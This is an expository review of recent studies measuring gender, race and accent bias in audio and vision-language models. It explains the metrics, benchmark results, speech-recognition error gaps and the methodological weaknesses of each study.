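The log odds ratio suits tests in which the model picks one of two words, such as "logical" or "emotional", to describe a speaker. Al Ali, Libovický and Lauscher (2026), in *Bias Mitigation in Audio-Enabled LLMs through Adversarial Training and Distillation Methods*, calculate it from four counts:

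LOR = log[(a × d) / (b × c)]

Here a and b are the numbers of men for whom the model chose the stereotypically masculine and feminine word, respectively, and c and d are the corresponding numbers for women. Zero means no association, a positive value means the choices follow the stereotype, and a negative value means they go against it. Qwen2-Audio chose the stereotypical word for 55% of men and 55% of women, which gives log[(55 × 55)/(45 × 45)], or 0.40. The same result would score 10 on total variation distance. Two newer models, Qwen3-Omni and Nemotron-3-Nano-Omni, had log odds ratios of 0.24 and 0.25.

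The log odds ratio is not affected by a general preference for one word. A model that calls 90% of men and 90% of women "emotional" scores zero, which is right for a test of unequal treatment. But the tester must decide in advance which word counts as masculine, so the measure can detect only the stereotypes the tester thought of.

### Testing models that refuse to describe people

Researchers have often tested vision-language models by showing them a photograph of a person and asking, for example, whether the person is a CEO or a secretary. Many models now decline to answer. In *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models*, Hirota, Boone and colleagues (2026) drew 300 prompts from each of four such benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and checked the answers by hand. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 81 to 100% of the prompts, depending on the benchmark, and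 GPT-5 refused 49 to 97%. Three models with downloadable weights refused 35 to 94%.

The researchers also counted "unsure" as a refusal. "Unsure" is a sensible reply to a question that can't be answered from a photograph, but it leaves the tester with too few answers to compare. The model may still treat people differently in the many tasks it doesn't refuse.

Hirota and colleagues therefore attached a photograph with the words "I've attached my photo" and requested something unrelated to it, rather than asking about the person. None of the models they checked for refusals declined. The photographs came from FairFace, a collection labelled with two genders and seven racial groups. The researchers matched the groups on other characteristics, so the photographs of women and men, for instance, had the same distribution of ages and races.

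The researchers tested 20 models on three tasks. In the first, each model wrote a story about an imaginary person, and a language model extracted the character's job, field of study, personality, education and family situation. In the second, each model explained 120 terms from six subjects, such as entropy or sonata form, and a language model judged which group's explanation was the most technical. In the third, each model answered 600 multiple-choice exam questions, and the researchers compared its accuracy between groups. The table gives the scores on a scale from 0 to 100.

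| Model | Stories, gender | Stories, race | Explanations, gender | Explanations, race | Exam, gender | Exam, race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo-7B | 27.0 | 24.6 | 2.8 | 5.1 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 47.8 | 22.5 | 2.3 | 4.8 | – | – |
| LLaVA-1.6-13B | 31.5 | 22.3 | 3.1 | 4.0 | – | – |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 24.4 | 26.9 | 3.7 | 4.1 | – | – |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 21.4 | 21.9 | 3.2 | 4.5 | 2.6 | 2.1 |
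| Qwen2-VL-7B | 37.8 | 22.2 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 27.3 | 21.9 | 3.8 | 4.7 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 35.1 | 23.9 | 10.4 | 4.4 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Gemma3-12B | 42.7 | 25.0 | 3.4 | 4.2 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| Gemma3-27B | 21.6 | 23.7 | 11.6 | 5.9 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| InternVL3-8B | 40.3 | 22.0 | 2.5 | 5.2 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| InternVL3-14B | 37.6 | 24.5 | 14.4 | 6.4 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| InternVL3-38B | 41.7 | 25.3 | 3.4 | 4.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
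| InternVL3.5-8B | 41.2 | 22.6 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 48.0 | 26.5 | 2.9 | 4.3 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 28.4 | 27.8 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.3 | 19.5 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21.6 | 17.7 | 3.4 | 3.8 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| GPT-4o | 26.3 | 21.2 | 6.9 | 3.9 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5 | 14.5 | 16.8 | 3.6 | 4.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The stories differed most. GPT-4o, for example, tended to write about mechanics for male users and nurses for female users. The four proprietary models averaged 19.0 on stories and the others 29.3, but on explanations the two averages were nearly equal. Larger models weren't consistently better, and a model's score on one task barely predicted its score on another, with correlations between −0.11 and 0.21. InternVL3-14B had the highest gender score on explanations but an ordinary one on the exam. A company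 that tests only one task therefore learns little about the rest of its product. All 20 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures are a poor guide to current models.

The small scores could be due to chance, and the table gives no margins of error. In each subject, the judge compared about 2,000 explanations for women with the same number for men. In 2,000 tosses of a fair coin, heads and tails typically differ by about 1.8% of the total, so an unbiased model could easily score 2 on explanations.

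The story scores have a similar problem. Hirota and colleagues use a different version of total variation distance that calculates how unevenly each job is divided between the groups and then averages over jobs. The nurses and mechanics in the earlier example would score 42 instead of 40. In this version, a rare job counts as much as a common one. If only two stories feature a beekeeper, there is an even chance that both beekeepers are the same gender, which gives that job a score of 100. With seven racial groups, chance divides rare jobs even more unevenly. This may partly explain why the race scores for stories all lie between 17 and 28, while the gender scores range from 14 to 48.

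The story prompt also tells the model to specify the character's gender. Suppose a model gives its characters the same gender as the user, which Hirota and colleagues consider acceptable, and tends to make female characters nurses, whoever the user is. Female users will then get more stories about nurses, but because of a stereotype about female characters rather than female users. A tester could separate the two effects by comparing only stories about women, some written for female users and some for male users.

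The photographs show different people, who may also differ in clothing, expression or lighting, so they aren't true pairs either. The researchers chose FairFace because its pictures are cropped closely around the face, which limits such differences.

### Auditing how a model treats its own user

Hirota and colleagues presented the photograph as the user's, which let them study how a model treats the person it is talking to instead of how it describes other people. Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Third-Person Audits* that research has concentrated on how models describe people and neglected how they treat users. A model may assess women's CVs fairly and still give a woman more hesitant advice about negotiating her own salary.

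Situated interaction auditing has been proposed as a common method for measuring bias. The tester keeps the request constant, varies what the message reveals about the user, and measures the quality, content and style of the reply. A message can reveal identity through names and similar markers, through dialect and writing style, or through a direct statement such as "I go to church". These cues are defined for text, but the list extends easily to speech, where an accent works much like a written dialect. An assistant with a memory may keep using such a cue long after the user last mentioned it.

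Under their design principles, an audit should use cues that occur in real messages and test them both separately and in combination. It should resemble real use, with several turns where possible. It should also measure several aspects of the reply, because unequal treatment may appear as simpler vocabulary or a shorter list of options even when the advice is broadly the same. The tester should choose these measures in advance, because trying thirty and reporting only the two that differ would make almost any model look biased.

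Abeliuk and colleagues tried the method on three models with Spanish requests for advice, each introduced by a Chilean name. Most differences were small and not statistically significant. The clearest were in employment advice, where GPT-4o mini used a more positive tone with users whose names suggest high social status, by 0.48 standard deviations. Qwen-2.5 did the opposite, by 0.37, and the newer Qwen-3.6 showed no significant difference in tone. The researchers didn't correct for the number of comparisons across all models, subjects and measures, so the employment result is best treated as a lead for further study.

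A name also conveys several traits at once. "María Quispe" suggests both ethnic origin and social class, and the experiment can't show which of them a model reacts to. The same problem arises with voices, since a recording conveys sex, age and region together.

### Weak points in the questions, voices, labels and judges

Many tests make the model choose between fixed options, because choices are easy to count. The options can include words the model would never use otherwise, such as "emotional" to describe a user. *Do Bias Benchmarks Generalise?* (2025) examined whether such choices predict how a model behaves in longer answers. The researchers trained speech models to choose stereotypical, anti-stereotypical or neutral options, then gave them realistic tasks that required long replies. Bias that appeared in the multiple-choice questions often disappeared or reversed in the long replies.

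The order of the options also affects the result. *When Voice Matters* (2025) found that speech models favour options in certain positions, and that the strength of this bias differs between male and female voices. If a model picks the first option more often for male voices, and "logical" always comes first, the result will look like a stereotype about men and logic. Shuffling the options a few times may not remove the effect.

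Artificial voices make matching easier, because a synthesiser can speak the same sentence in many voices with no background noise. But they may lack the variety of real speech, and a model may respond to traces of the software. Holtermann and colleagues had this problem with a program they used to change the pitch of recordings. It altered the models' answers even when the change in pitch was too small to notice, so they ran their comparison recordings through it as well. Recordings of real people avoid such traces, but the speakers are usually reading aloud or acting, so they don't sound quite as they would in conversation.

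Nearly all of these studies divide speakers into male and female because their datasets do, so they can't show how a model treats non-binary people. The division also hides variation within each group. Holtermann and colleagues found that the models' word choice shifted along the whole range of pitch, so women with low voices may get different replies than women with high voices, and an average over all women won't reveal that. Reporting results for gender and race separately can likewise miss a problem that affects only older Black women, for example.

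Open-ended replies avoid the problems of fixed options, but there are thousands of them to read, so testers usually use a language model to judge them. These model judges are reliable for simple facts. A person who checked 2,280 attributes extracted for *VIBE* agreed with 97% of them. In a check by Hirota and colleagues, people and the model agreed on which of two explanations was more technical in 97 of 100 pairs.

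AI judges are less reliable when they rate quality. Abeliuk and colleagues compared an AI judge's ratings with the average of three people's and found a rank correlation of 0.42 for helpfulness and 0.56 for how technical a reply was, where 1 is perfect agreement. The people agreed with one another even less, so part of the problem is that helpfulness is hard to define. People can also notice differences between replies that an AI judge misses. An AI judge's finding of no difference is therefore weaker evidence than it appears, at least for tone and helpfulness.

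Even with perfect judges, a low bias score doesn't prove that a system is fair. An AI interviewer that rates every applicant "competent, average pay" will get a score of zero because its ratings don't vary with the applicant's voice, even though they don't vary with the quality of the answers either. Testers can detect this by including applicants whose answers are clearly better and checking whether they get higher ratings.

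### Bias that appears later in a conversation

Most tests examine a single reply, but people talk to assistants for many turns. *DyMT-ESB* (Hida, Kaneko and colleagues, 2026) studied longer, text-only conversations. It started with 240 stereotypes about age, appearance, disability, gender, race and religion. For each stereotype, GPT-4o mini played the user and wrote questions related to it without stating it, adapting each question to the previous answers. Another copy of GPT-4o mini judged whether each reply endorsed or reinforced the stereotype.

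When six models were asked directly about the stereotypes in a single turn, between 2 and 13% of the replies were biased. In five-turn conversations, the share with at least one biased reply was higher. For Llama 3.1 it was 19%, compared with 4% in the single-turn test. When the conversations were extended to ten turns, a further 8 to 11%, depending on the model, had their first biased reply after the fifth turn, so a five-turn test would have recorded them as free of bias.

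The share of biased replies at each turn went up and down without a steady trend, so this result doesn't mean that models become more biased as a conversation goes on. More turns give a model more chances to produce a biased reply. If every reply had an independent 3% chance of being biased, 14% of conversations would contain a biased reply after five turns and 26% after ten. That rise of 12 percentage points is about as large as the one the researchers found. The problem still matters in practice, because a user who talks to an assistant every day has many chances to receive a biased reply.

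In 5 to 10% of conversations, replies went from biased to unbiased and back to biased. A tester who sees an unbiased reply after a biased one therefore can't assume that the model has corrected itself.

The labels are fairly reliable but not precise. On 125 replies, the judge's agreement with the majority of three human raters, all co-authors of the paper, was 0.70, where 1 is perfect. The raters' agreement with one another was 0.76. The study measured whether models endorse stereotypes about groups and didn't vary the user's identity. It is still unknown whether a voice or a face has a similar delayed effect.

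A paired test of a long conversation is difficult to design. If the user's lines adapt to the model's replies, the two conversations soon differ in content, and the tester can no longer attribute a difference to the voice. If the lines are fixed, they stop making sense as replies. On a five-point coherence scale, adaptive conversations averaged 4.6 or more for each of the first three models listed in the paper, while conversations from an older benchmark with fixed user lines averaged 3.0 to 3.2. As a compromise, the tester could run many adaptive conversations for each voice and compare what the user has obtained by the end, such as the salary the assistant recommends. This would measure the voice's effect on the whole conversation, including any follow-up questions the voice prompted.

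### Should output ever depend on who is asking?

Paired tests usually count any reliable difference as bias. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, object that this equates fairness with ignoring groups. They found that 32 of the 37 fairness benchmarks they reviewed for language models are built on that idea. Some differences between groups are facts, and a model that treats every group alike will get questions about them wrong. For example, compulsory military service in the United States applies only to men. A shop there that bans headwear may refuse a baseball cap, but the law generally requires it to allow a hijab.

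The researchers wrote eight benchmarks with 2,000 questions each. In half of the questions, the right answer distinguishes between two groups, and in the other half it treats them the same. They calculate two scores. Difference awareness is the share of the first half that the model answers correctly. Contextual awareness shows whether it draws distinctions only where it should:

Contextual awareness = A / (A + D + E)

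A is the number of correct distinctions, and D and E count the times the model favoured one group or the other when it should have treated them alike. If a model answers 700 of the first 1,000 questions correctly and draws 300 false distinctions in the rest, both its scores are 0.7. A model that never distinguishes between groups scores zero for difference awareness.

Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9b scored at least 0.95 on older fairness tests but rarely scored above 0.75 on the new ones. Instructions to avoid bias usually made difference awareness worse. For example, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation might then answer that neither sex was. Instructions to pay more attention to differences led the models to draw more distinctions where none belonged.

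The researchers acknowledge that these benchmarks have limits. They use multiple-choice questions, and half of the benchmarks are explicitly about the United States. Four depend on value judgements, such as who may wear a war bonnet to a costume party, so a tester with other values could reject the expected answers.

Hirota and colleagues defend the stricter view for their own tasks. They argue that nobody can tell from a face how much algebra someone knows, so a model that gives women a simpler explanation must be inferring their ability from their gender, which is stereotyping. They cite Wang and colleagues in support, although that paper mainly argues for recognising differences. They make an exception for matching a character's gender to the user's, and they left age out of the study because a simpler explanation may suit a child.

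The two positions conflict less than they appear to. Wang and colleagues' questions name the groups and include a reason why membership might matter, such as a law, while Hirota and colleagues' prompts include no such reason. For an explanation of algebra or an exam question, equal treatment is the better standard, because the model can only guess the user's group and the guess isn't relevant. But someone who sends a photograph and asks which shade of make-up would suit her wants an answer that depends on her skin, and a test should not penalise the model for giving one.

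Bias in stories and recommendations is harder to judge. Wang and colleagues consider open-ended storytelling too loosely specified for their measures, because nobody has said whether the characters should reflect the world as it is or as it ought to be. On that view, a high score is a reason to investigate, but deciding whether the result is unfair takes further argument. The wording of a prompt can also invite different answers for different groups. One task in *VIBE* prompts the model to suggest hobbies "based on the implicit context from the audio". A model that suggests different hobbies to men and women may be relying on a stereotype, but it is also following an instruction to use the voice.

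The most difficult cases are adaptations that help some members of a group and insult others. A voice assistant that speaks more slowly to people with a foreign accent may help a recent immigrant and annoy someone who has spoken English all her life. Abeliuk and colleagues say that distinguishing appropriate adaptation from unequal treatment is an open problem, and they warn that making all replies equal could remove useful sensitivity to context. Sometimes the system can avoid guessing by letting the user choose. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a translation program can offer both "she is a doctor" and "he is a doctor" for the Turkish sentence "o bir doktor", which doesn't specify the doctor's sex.

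## How replies change with the user's voice and face

A model can reply differently to the same request when the user's voice or face changes. Researchers found such differences in most of the audio and vision-language models they tested in 2025 and 2026, but their size varies greatly with the model and the task. Most of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results are better evidence of how the bias works than of how large it is in current products.

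### Describing a speaker

Holtermann and colleagues gave eight audio language models 1,370 recordings of everyday speech and asked which of two words better described the speaker. The words came from 12 pairs of professions, such as "lawyer" and "legal assistant", and 12 pairs of adjectives, such as "logical" and "emotional". Each question had three wordings, so each model made 49,320 choices about professions and the same number about adjectives.

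To compare this with text, the researchers replaced the recording with its transcript and put a common male or female name before it. They report this comparison for four models. The table gives the log odds ratios, which are positive when the choices follow the stereotype.

| Model | Professions, voice | Professions, name in text | Adjectives, voice | Adjectives, name in text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
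| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.63 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 0.32 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o Audio | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| MERaLiON-1 | 0.08 | – | 0.08 | – |
| MERaLiON-2 | 0.04 | – | 0.01 | – |
| Voxtral | 0.03 | – | −0.04 | – |
| Llama-Omni | 0.02 | – | −0.01 | – |

A model with no general preference for either word would score 0.63 if it picked the stereotypical profession for 58% of speakers, and 0.23 if it did so for 53%. Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore leans towards the stereotype but doesn't apply it to everyone.

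The paper's margins of error are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats all 49,320 choices as independent although they come from 1,370 recordings and a smaller number of speakers. The result for Gemini 2.5 Pro is large enough to remain statistically significant under a stricter test, but the values of 0.08 and 0.09 might not be.

Holtermann and colleagues conclude that voice amplifies bias beyond what text produces. For professions, the results for three of the four models fit that conclusion, but those for GPT-4o Audio contradict it. The comparison also changes both the input, from text to speech, and the gender cue, from a name to a voice. A name can suggest age or ethnic origin, while a voice can also convey mood. The experiment does show that three models reacted more to the sound of a woman or a man than to a typed name. To isolate the effect of speech, researchers could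 use the same names in both conditions, spoken in one and typed in the other.

The researchers also asked each model to identify the speaker's gender. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 99% of the time, Voxtral 54% and Llama-Omni 36%. Models that were right more than 80% of the time had clearly higher log odds ratios. Holtermann and colleagues argue that learning to detect gender leads models to discriminate by it, and that benchmarks that reward gender recognition therefore encourage bias.

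This is plausible, because a model that extracts nothing about gender from a voice can't use it to treat women and men differently. But the evidence comes from only seven models, since GPT-4o Audio declined to name anyone's gender. The models that detected gender well also tended to be larger and more capable, so something else about them could explain the bias. A model's replies can also vary with a voice even when the model can't classify it. Voxtral identified gender at close to chance, yet it chose the stereotypically female profession for 61% of the lowest-pitched recordings and 65% of the highest-pitched ones, although the two sets may not have contained the same sentences.

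In another task, each model received a man's and a woman's recording of the same words and wrote a short profile of each speaker. The odds that Gemini 2.5 Pro used the word "authoritative" were about ten times higher for men, and the odds of "collaborative" were about five times higher for women. This set-up probably exaggerates the difference, because the prompt required the model to give the two speakers different roles, such as leader and supporter, and the model could base this choice only on their voices.

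### Stories, hobbies and shopping advice

Users seldom ask an assistant to guess their profession. Lin and colleagues tested 12 models on open-ended tasks: suggesting three hobbies, writing a story about an imaginary person, profiling a customer in a luxury shop, and describing an actor's prospects for a casting director. The table shows the average score for each task, on a scale from 0 (identical replies) to 100 (no overlap), and the number of models with a statistically significant difference.

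| Task | Gender, average score | Gender, significant | Accent, average score | Accent, significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbies | 14.0 | 12 of 12 | 12.3 | 6 of 12 |
| Story | 12.1 | 12 of 12 | 9.9 | 6 of 12 |
| Shop customer | 10.6 | 12 of 12 | 11.7 | 3 of 12 |
| Casting | 6.1 | 12 of 12 | 8.3 | 3 of 12 |

The evidence for gender is much stronger than the evidence for accent, even though the average scores are similar. The accent test used one recording from each of 406 people, divided among six first languages, and small groups produce high scores by chance. One model's score of 16 for accent on hobbies, for example, was not statistically significant. All the speakers had learned English as a second language, so the test compares only foreign accents and can't show whether models treat native speakers differently.

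Some statistically significant differences were too small for any user to notice, such as Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's score of 0.6 for gender on casting. At the other extreme, DeSTA scored 46 on hobbies, where it tended to suggest baking and yoga to women and hiking and martial arts to men. Scores depended as much on the task as on the model. Qwen2-Audio scored 38 on stories but 17 on hobbies, while DeSTA scored higher on hobbies than on stories. All the models scored low when they reviewed a job candidate.

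Some of these differences would matter more to a user than others. When DeSTA played the shop assistant, it described a male speaker as a customer who didn't need to worry about price, and a female speaker who said the same words as a "Mid-Tier Practical Buyer". If a real shop used such a profile to decide which products or offers to show, the woman would have fewer choices. Sending men to the menswear department is harder to object to. The stories don't always favour men. In one example, the character for a male voice was a mechanic who had dropped out of high school, and the character for a female voice was a librarian with a degree.

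In the gender test, the actors performed each sentence in six emotions. If women and men act sadness or anger differently, a model may be reacting partly to the performance, and the test's large number of speakers doesn't remove this weakness.

### Polite replies that help less

None of these tasks has a right answer, so they reveal little about whether one person gets worse help than another. *The Voice Behind the Words*, by Bokkahalli Satish, Minixhofer and colleagues (2026), examined the quality of the help directly. They wrote 40 questions of the kind people ask assistants, added a version of each with hesitations, and used voice cloning to produce all 80 in 12 voices. There was one male and one female voice for each of six accents: Chinese, Eastern European, Indian, Latin American, mainstream US and southern British. Three models answered every recording, giving 2,880 replies.

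An AI judge rated each reply from 1 to 5 without any information about the speaker. Accent made no significant difference to the average rating across the three models. When the judge compared two replies to the same question, it rated replies to Eastern European voices more helpful 142 times and less helpful 192 times, a significant difference. The models gave some voices less specific advice but stayed polite to everyone, and the judge rated both replies equally respectful in 88% of the comparisons.

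People noticed larger differences. Eighteen raters, who also knew nothing about the speakers, chose the most and least helpful of four replies at a time. From 420 such choices the researchers estimated a worth π for each accent, which gives the probability that people prefer a reply to accent a over a reply to accent b:

P(a over b) = π_a / (π_a + π_b)

Replies to the US accent had a worth of 0.202 and replies to the Eastern European accent had a worth of 0.114, so raters would prefer the reply to the US accent 64% of the time. They would prefer it to the reply to a Chinese accent 62% of the time. The AI judge's rankings imply that it would prefer the reply to one accent over the reply to another at most 55% of the time. But the human raters didn't always rank replies to native speakers highest. They ranked replies to the Indian accent first, ahead of the US accent, and replies to the southern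 British accent fourth.

The AI judge rated replies to the Eastern European woman's voice lowest, at 3.15 on average, and replies to the southern British woman's voice highest, at 3.62. It gave a 1 or a 2 to 42% of the replies to the Eastern European woman and 25% of those to the British woman. These poor replies were mostly vague, and their median length was 269 characters, about half that of the good ones.

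The study used only one voice for each combination of accent and gender, so the "Eastern European woman" is a synthesised version of one person's voice. Something about that voice other than its accent or gender could have caused the difference. The study shows that the quality of help can vary with the voice, but not which accents lead to worse help.

Poor speech recognition may also explain part of the gap. The researchers asked the models to transcribe the recordings and calculated the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. LFM2-Audio had an error rate of 15% for southern British voices and 57% for Eastern European ones, partly because it sometimes answered the question instead of transcribing it. Its helpfulness ratings for those two accents differed by 0.59 points. Qwen3-Omni transcribed all six accents about equally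 well, and its ratings varied by only 0.14 points. It produced four of the 879 poor replies.

When asked to name the speaker's accent, the three models answered "mainstream US" for 171 of 180 recordings. Any reaction to accent therefore doesn't depend on the model's ability to name it. Qwen3-Omni did recognise the speaker's gender 98% of the time, yet Al Ali and colleagues measured a lower log odds ratio for this model than for the older Qwen2-Audio, so better detection probably doesn't always bring more bias.

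### Why accuracy can stay the same when content changes

The speaker's gender has little effect on how many exam questions a model gets right. Wei, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Ear of the Listener*, tested nine models on 400 multiple-choice questions converted into speech in English, Chinese and Korean. They used a male and a female voice, several accents and different orders of the answer options.

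Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered 80.6% of the English questions spoken in the female voice and 81.0% of those spoken in the male voice. With the options in their original order, it did slightly better with the female voice in Chinese and Korean. When the researchers reversed the options, it did slightly better with the male voice in all three languages. Gaps this small and inconsistent are what chance would produce. Reversing the options had a larger effect, lowering accuracy by up to 6.75 percentage points. The researchers used only one synthetic voice for each gender, so the test needs repeating with more speakers.

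Individual answers can change with the voice even if the totals match. Wei and colleagues found that agreement between a model's answers across voices and accents was about 0.4 to 0.8, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Some of this inconsistency would probably occur between any two recordings. The answers became more consistent when the model transcribed the question before answering it, as a pipeline does.

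The user's voice affects stories and hobbies more than exam answers because of how a model chooses its words. The model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the voice may shift those probabilities slightly. If a female voice adds 0.3 to the log odds of a word, a probability of 95% rises to 96%, but a probability of 50% rises to 57%. The correct answer to an exam question often has a high probability because the question determines it. A request for hobbies has many acceptable answers with similar probabilities, so the same small shift changes the answer far more often.

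The way a system selects words can magnify the difference. Lin and colleagues had their models always pick the most probable word. If the only options are "baking" and "hiking", and "baking" has a probability of 51% for women and 49% for men, such a model suggests baking to every woman and hiking to every man. A product that picks words at random according to their probabilities would suggest baking to women only two percentage points more often than to men.

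A multiple-choice exam score also measures only whether the model chose the right letter. Two explanations of compound interest can both be correct even if one includes a worked example and the other is two sentences long. A developer who checks only accuracy will miss this difference.

### Errors in recognising speech

A model may also give a worse reply because it got the user's words wrong. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, tested nine freely available speech recognisers on about 43,000 recordings from two collections. In one collection, Black speakers had the highest word error rate with every recogniser. The speakers in that collection were all in the United States and read from the same set of sentences, so differences in vocabulary can't explain the result.

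The most accurate recogniser on that collection, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, got 8.5% of words wrong for Black speakers and 2.8% for White speakers. In 2020, Koenecke and colleagues found that five commercial systems made about twice as many errors for Black speakers as for White speakers. The recordings and systems differ, so the comparison is rough, but it shows no evidence that the relative gap has closed as errors have become rarer.

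The ratio can mislead on its own. Wav2Vec2, the oldest design in the test, had the smallest ratio between the worst-served and best-served groups, but only because it performed poorly for every group. It got about 42% of Black speakers' words wrong. A user would be better off with Qwen3-ASR, which is less equal but far more accurate.

Reading aloud leaves out many of a dialect's distinctive features, such as its grammar and vocabulary, so the gap in this test must come from pronunciation, recording conditions or both. In ordinary conversation, dialect words could cause more errors.

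The other collection notes each speaker's accent, and every recogniser did worst on Indian and African accents. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B had error rates between 4.4% and 8.0% across six accents. Whisper-large-v3 had an error rate of 19.0% on Indian accents, compared with 13.2% for the smaller Whisper-medium, because it often added words that nobody had said. It turned "perhaps you should just grow sea monkeys" into "perhaps we should just go and see what happens". Such changes of meaning made up about 9% of its added words on Indian-accented speech, and most of the rest were repeated phrases or minor function words. But a language model that receives an altered sentence will respond to something the user didn't say, even if it treats all its users fairly.

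Tests on clean recordings can understate the gap in error rates between accents. With moderate background noise, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B's error rate rose from 7.8% to 11.3% for Indian accents but fell slightly for Canadian accents. An assistant may therefore work much worse for a user with an Indian accent in a noisy kitchen than results on clean recordings suggest.

Ginjala and colleagues found no sign that speech recognisers built on large language models were more unequal by race than other recognisers. They had suspected a difference because large language models learn mainly from standard written English. For accents, the design of the part that processes sound seemed to matter more than the size of the language model.

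### Changing only the face

*Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes FOCUS, a dataset of 480 pictures made from 48 photographs of people in six occupations. The researchers used an image generator to edit the face in each photograph, producing a man and a woman from each of five racial groups while keeping the clothing, background and lighting the same.

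Researchers showed five vision-language models two versions of the same photograph and asked which person earned more, which was more educated, or which the user would feel more comfortable approaching. The photographs contained no information that could answer these questions. The models usually chose men as the higher earners and women as the people to approach. On income, they tended to choose White men most often and Black women least often.

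A choice between two options shows the direction of a bias better than its strength, because even a faint preference can produce the same answer every time. Gemini 2.5 Pro's choices were almost completely one-sided in 79% of the pairings between groups on income, but in only 3% on comfort. The researchers discarded 19% of all comparisons, mainly because models refused to answer, so the results leave out the judgements that models refused to make.

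Changing the question format could reverse the result. GPT-5 tended to pick the man as more educated when choosing between two people, but gave women slightly higher education levels when it saw one picture at a time and selected a level. It gave men higher salary estimates in both formats.

Chen and colleagues also gave the models a short biography along with the portrait and asked for a recommended salary. The recommendation often changed when the face changed but the biography didn't. The racial gaps were largest for chief executives, and in some other occupations they shrank or reversed. A few very high salaries can distort these averages, so this result is less certain than those from the two-way choices.

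Editing only the face appears to remove a source of error. Gemini's salary estimates differed by gender about twice as much on VisBias, an older collection of ordinary photographs in which clothing and background vary, as on the face-edited images. Some of the apparent reaction to faces may therefore be a reaction to clothing and background. However, the generator sometimes changed a person's expression, apparent age or hair, and if it made one group look older or friendlier, the models may have responded to that.

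### Guessing when the answer is "unknown"

A model should decline to choose when a picture doesn't show the answer to the question. *Melange* (Rezaei, Asgary and Jalili Sabet, 2026) tests whether models do this, using scenarios from BBQ, a widely used text benchmark. In one scenario, a man and a woman are late for a board meeting, and the right answer to which of them was the secretary is "unknown". For each of 12,640 scenarios, the researchers generated ten pictures of the two people. They matched the pair on age, gender and race, except for whichever of these the question was about.

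On average, the 23 models gave the neutral answer 79% of the time when given text and 50% when given a picture. All 23 did worse with pictures, but the drop varied widely. Qwen2.5-VL-72B fell from 95% to 85%, while InternVL3.5-38B fell from 91% to 38%. Larger models were fairer within the Qwen2.5-VL family but not in general.

In a separate check, Rezaei and colleagues asked seven of the models questions such as which person looked wealthier, and each identified the relevant characteristic 90 to 95% of the time. LLaVA-OneVision-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-72B were both correct about 93% of the time, but in the bias test LLaVA chose "unknown" for 8% of the scenarios and Qwen for 90%. A model can therefore recognise a characteristic in a picture without using it, which is further reason to doubt that good gender detection must lead to bias in voice systems.

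When models picked one of the two people, they followed the stereotype 73% of the time with pictures and 85% with text. But they picked someone more than twice as often with pictures. Multiplying the averages suggests that stereotypical answers roughly doubled as a share of all answers.

The comparison between text and pictures isn't exact. The text describes what happened as well as who was there, while the main picture test omits that description. Adding a neutral description of the scene recovered about 5 of the 29 percentage points. BBQ has been public since 2022, so some models may have learned to answer its text questions with "unknown". That answer is always right in this test, so a model that gave it every time would get a perfect score.

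### Matching a voice to an avatar

In video calls and games, a model may receive both a user's voice and their appearance, and the two may suggest different genders. In *Whose Voice, Whose Avatar?*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to act as a teammate in a video game, a role similar to PUBG Ally's. Each model received a description of the situation, a spoken suggestion from another player, and pictures of a male and a female avatar. It chose the avatar that would make it more likely to follow the suggestion. The researchers combined 35 situations, 10 synthetic voices and 16 pairs of avatars, each pair shown in both orders, for 11,200 trials per model.

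Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the avatar whose gender matched the voice in 98% of trials. Gemini 3 Flash Preview did so in 95% and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 87%. The other seven models scored between 50% and 55%, where 50% is chance.

A model can score near 50% and still be biased. Gemma-3n-E2B nearly always picked the first avatar and InteractiveOmni-8B nearly always picked the second, but each avatar appeared equally often in both positions, so these preferences cancelled out in the total. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B matched the voice in only 55% of trials, but its choices depended strongly on the type of game. It chose the male avatar in 82% of trials for a combat game and 43% for a relaxed collecting game, and it favored men for combat whether the voice was male or female.

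Matching may not harm anyone. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched women's voices with female avatars about as reliably as men's with male ones, so neither gender was at a disadvantage relative to the other. The prompt also forced the model to pick one of two avatars, and it might be reasonable to pick the one more likely to belong to the speaker. Kim and colleagues note that matching could even count as respecting the gender that a user's voice indicates.

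People whose voice and appearance don't fit the expected pair are at risk, including some transgender and non-binary people, women with low voices, and players who enjoy using an avatar of another gender. If a game assigned avatars based on voice, it would misrepresent some of these players, which is a representational harm. They could avoid this if the game let them choose their own avatars. If an AI teammate ignored a player's good advice because their voice and avatar didn't match, the player would also get less help from it, and choosing an avatar wouldn't solve that.

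Qwen2.5-Omni-7B prefers male avatars in combat. If this preference affected play, a woman with a female avatar would have more trouble leading her team, even if her voice matched her avatar.
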